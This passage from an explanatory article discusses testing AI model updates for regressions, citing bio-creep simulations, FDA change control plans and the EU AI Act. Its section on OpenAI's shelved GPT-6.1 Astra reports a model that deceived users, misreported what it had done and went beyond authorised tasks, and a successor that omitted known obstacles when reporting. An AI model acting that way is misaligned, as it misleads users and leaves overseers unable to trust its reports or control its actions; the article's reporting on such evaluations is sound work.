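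Feng and colleagues therefore propose comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. Their policies also limit the errors that accumulate over many tests. One policy allows an average of 0.2 bad approvals over a window of 15 rounds. Dividing that allowance evenly limits each candidate's chance of wrongful approval to about 1.3%, compared with 5% under the simpler policies. Another relaxes the limit whenever a new version proves clearly better than the previous benchmark.

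Both policies controlled bio-creep in the simulations. When performance rose and fell across versions, the policy that compared each new version only with the latest one had the best average performance, because its looser tests let more improvements through. The best policy therefore depends on what the manufacturer is likely to propose, which a regulator can't know in advance.

The simulations assume a constant population and accurate records of who was ill. Feng's team warns that controlling errors becomes extremely difficult if the ranking of versions keeps changing. The airline could face that problem whenever its refund rules change, since an old version's correct answers might become wrong. The airline would then need new test questions and a working copy of every approved version to run them on. A company that rents its model may lose access to old versions when the provider retires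 them.

A smaller margin slows the decline but requires more checked requests. Suppose two versions are equally accurate, but each gets 6% of requests right that the other gets wrong. With the usual 5% risk of a wrong approval, the airline would need about 7,400 checked requests for an 80% chance of showing that the new version is at most one percentage point worse. With a margin of two percentage points, it would need about 1,900.

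### What the FDA and the EU require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying for permission each time. The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of the intended changes;
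- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

The assessment compares the device with each change against the unchanged device. US law also blocks one route to bio-creep. Many manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. However, the law does not require the comparison with every approved version that Feng and colleagues propose.

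A general chatbot doesn't need such a plan unless its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease.

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. The rule describes the airline's voucher loop well, but not a one-off side effect such as no longer mentioning cash refunds.

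Article 15(4) doesn't specify a test or an acceptable error rate, but other parts of the Act require providers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and thresholds defined beforehand, keep technical documentation and monitor the systems in use. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the rules. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exception is similar to the FDA's plans.

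These duties have not started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Whether Article 15(4) covers a chatbot depends on the chatbot's purpose. Zara, the agent that interviews job candidates, would probably count as high-risk in the EU, while the airline's refund assistant probably wouldn't. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because many people use it. Separate rules require the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce serious risks. It is unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if its weights change only when engineers release an update.

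### The release that OpenAI stopped

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI's internal tests led it to stop the model's release in September 2026, a month before the planned launch. In the tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which public reports do not identify.

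Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the updated model was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. Mint describes a choice between making the model more persistent and preventing unsafe or unauthorised actions. Training that rewards a model for continuing despite obstacles could plausibly also teach it to ignore limits on what it is allowed to do, but OpenAI has not published an experiment showing that this was the cause.

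The decision shows that fixed tests can stop an update when the developer already looks for that kind of fault. The card for GPT-6 Astra, published weeks earlier, listed tests of whether the model obeyed restrictions and whether it deceived users. OpenAI has not published GPT-6.1's failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short or what score would have passed.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The company also found that the model had become less resistant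 to jailbreaks, and adjusted its refusals in response.

OpenAI therefore released GPT-6.2 with a known regression in how it reports its work, one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had missed the company's standard. The regression may be smaller than in GPT-6.1, but no public figures compare the two. The result also resembles Feng's simulations, where a new version is similar or better on most measures and slightly worse on one. Thezvi goes further and argues that similar scores are a sign of falling behind, because tests become more misleading and the challenges grow, though this is an argument about the trend, not a measurement of GPT-6.2.

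### The cost of waiting

Delaying an update leaves known faults in use. Suppose the March assistant gives 500 wrong answers a month because of a fault that the April version fixes. The engineers consider testing April for another month, because a serious side effect could cause 3,000 errors before they roll it back. If all errors are equally bad, the delay is worthwhile only if there is more than about a 17% chance (500 ÷ 3,000) that April has such a side effect and the extra testing finds it. If the testing would find only half of such side effects, the chance that April has one must exceed one in three.

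Yin and colleagues found that roughly 15% to 24% of the software fixes they studied went wrong. If updates went wrong about as often, another month of testing would be hard to justify in this example unless it found nearly every fault. But an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers can do more harm than thousands of clumsy replies, so even a small chance of such a break-in could justify a long delay. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, which left its users without the model's improvements for nearly two months.

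The airline can reduce the harm from waiting by separating urgent repairs from other changes. It could correct the refund fault with a temporary instruction in the system prompt while it tests the new weights, though the instruction needs a quick test too. It could also agree on the tests and acceptance criteria before training starts, as the FDA's plans require, so that engineers don't spend the month deciding what counts as a failure.
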